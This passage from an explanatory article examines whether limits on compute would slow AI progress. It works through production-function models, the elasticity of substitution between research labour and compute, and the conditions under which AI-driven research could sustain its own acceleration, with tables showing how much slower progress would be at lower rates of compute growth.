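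Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean:

capability = compute × (efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and an efficiency of 50, which multiply to give a capability of 5,000. Doubling efficiency to 100 doubles capability to 10,000. Doubling efficiency again, to 200, adds nothing, because the lab doesn't have enough compute to use the better method. But if the lab then doubles its compute to 200, capability rises fourfold to 40,000, because the extra chips also let it use the better method. If AI progress worked this way, a shortage of chips would eventually stop it, however good the methods became.

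The real constraint is probably less strict. Cunningham and colleagues accept the evidence that new methods have brought larger gains at large scale, but they point out that developers may have looked for such methods because they expected their training runs to grow. If compute stopped growing, developers would have more reason to search for methods that improve a run of fixed size. Past data can't show how many such methods exist, because compute grew throughout the period studied.

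### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

Researchers need ideas and code to find better methods, and compute to test them. AI agents can enormously increase the supply of research labour. If compute stays fixed, how much this speeds up progress depends on how well labour can replace experiments.

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. If labour and compute have equal weights:

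output = (½ × labourʳ + ½ × computeʳ)^(1 ÷ r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which this formula treats as constant. The higher σ is, the more easily either input can replace the other. When it is low, more of one input is of little use without more of the other. The formula doesn't work as written when σ is 1, and output is then the square root of the product of labour and compute. The table shows output when both inputs start at 1 and labour grows while compute stays fixed.

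| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit |

An elasticity of 0.5 corresponds to a project that takes one month of thinking and programming, followed by one month of running experiments. Researchers who think and program ten times as fast finish in 1.1 months instead of 2, so they complete 1.8 times as many projects. Even infinitely fast researchers could only double the number of completed projects, because the experiments would still take a month.

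The result also depends on the weights given to labour and compute. Cottier and colleagues' cost study put staff at between 29% and 49% of development costs, which suggests that labour may deserve less than half the weight. If labour has a weight of one third and compute two thirds, unlimited labour at an elasticity of 0.5 raises output by only 50%.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the price of compute relative to researchers' pay. If compute became ten times cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that wants the most research for its money would use 100 times as much compute per researcher as before with an elasticity of 2, but only about three times as much with an elasticity of 0.5. Labs' responses to falling compute prices should therefore show how easily they can replace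 one input with the other.

Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The data are poor, and it is also unclear whether useful experiments have to get larger as the leading models do. If a lab's research compute quadruples in a year and its experiments stay the same size, it can run four times as many. If experiments have to grow fivefold to remain informative about the largest models, it can run only 80% as many as before. Gundlach's findings make the second case more plausible, since a method that shows its value only at large scale has to be tested at large scale.

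AI agents could still get more out of a fixed amount of compute by choosing experiments better. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions by people and by Claude. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, did better than the human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. A lab that runs fewer failed experiments needs fewer chips to make the same discovery, though it still needs compute to run the experiments it chooses.

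A lab could settle much of this by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute, although that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of some of the people. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

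If AI systems speed up research enough, they could in theory keep accelerating progress without more compute or staff. Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, calculated what this would take by following one improvement through a cycle.

A 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 0.065 points. A better model then adds to the lab's research effort, and more research effort raises efficiency again. Efficiency and research inputs have each grown about 3 times a year, so the model assumes that 1% more research effort eventually produces 1% more efficiency. The improvement sustains itself if each cycle adds at least as much as the one before, which requires:

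6.5 × increase in research effort per ECI point > 1

increase per point > 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 15%

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did. To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive:

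4^(1 ÷ 16) ≈ 1.09

That is 9% per point, well below 15%. A 1% improvement would then lead to another of about 0.6%, then 0.35%, and so on, adding up to about 2.4%. AI research at this level more than doubles the effect of other progress, but the improvements shrink toward zero without that progress. To reach 15% per point over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to increase ninefold.

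The figure of 9% per point is probably too high. It relies on engineers' own impressions of a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point. Programming is also only part of research, which includes waiting for experiments.

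However, the effect of each point is probably rising, because recent models are useful for much more of the research than earlier ones. The 9% is an average since early 2025, so the newest models may already be above it. OpenAI's researchers have been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, which suggests they find the agents increasingly valuable.

An acceleration could also be brief. AI agents are best at improving things that a computer can measure quickly, such as the speed of a program, but some of these have limited room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Once agents had made the easy improvements, progress would again depend on the slower parts of research, including large experiments. In a 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing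 three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) gave an 8% chance.

### What slower growth in compute would cost

At the rates assumed above, effective compute grows 15-fold in a year. The next table shows how long the same increase would take if training compute grew more slowly. In the middle column, methods keep improving at the present pace. In the right-hand column, growth in research compute and staff slows in the same proportion as growth in training compute, and progress in methods slows with it.

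| Growth in compute per year | Methods still improve 3 times a year | Methods slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3.4 times | 14 months | 16 months |
| 2.5 times | 16 months | 21 months |
| 1.5 times | 22 months | 48 months |
| no growth | 30 months | never |

If a lab's computing power could grow only as fast as the world's chip supply, 3.4-fold a year, progress that now takes a year would take two to four months longer, a modest delay. The delay would become serious if spending stopped rising and computing power grew only because chips got cheaper, about 1.5-fold a year. The same progress would then take from nearly two years to four.

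A lab that keeps hiring could fall between the two columns. Suppose research compute grows 1.5 times a year, the research staff triples each year, and the two count equally towards research effort. Research effort and efficiency then both grow about 2.1 times a year, which brings the time to 28 months. AI agents could replace the new staff, but only as far as labour can replace experiments, and Whitfill and Wu couldn't establish how far that is.

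Forecasters disagree about how likely such a slowdown is. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker consider the problem, including the possibility that the economy is too small to sustain the present growth in compute. Basil Halperin, one of Cunningham's co-authors, calls this running out of GDP. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects research to change first. In May 2026 he gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

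AI progressed quickly in 2026 even though the largest known training runs grew slowly. This doesn't show that compute matters less than it used to, because the leading labs' total compute grew about fourfold in 2025 and their spending on it has kept rising steeply. Their researchers have therefore had far more chips for experiments and AI agents, which may be why methods improved so quickly. The first real test of the table's right-hand column will come when growth slows in a leading lab's total compute, not only in its largest training run.
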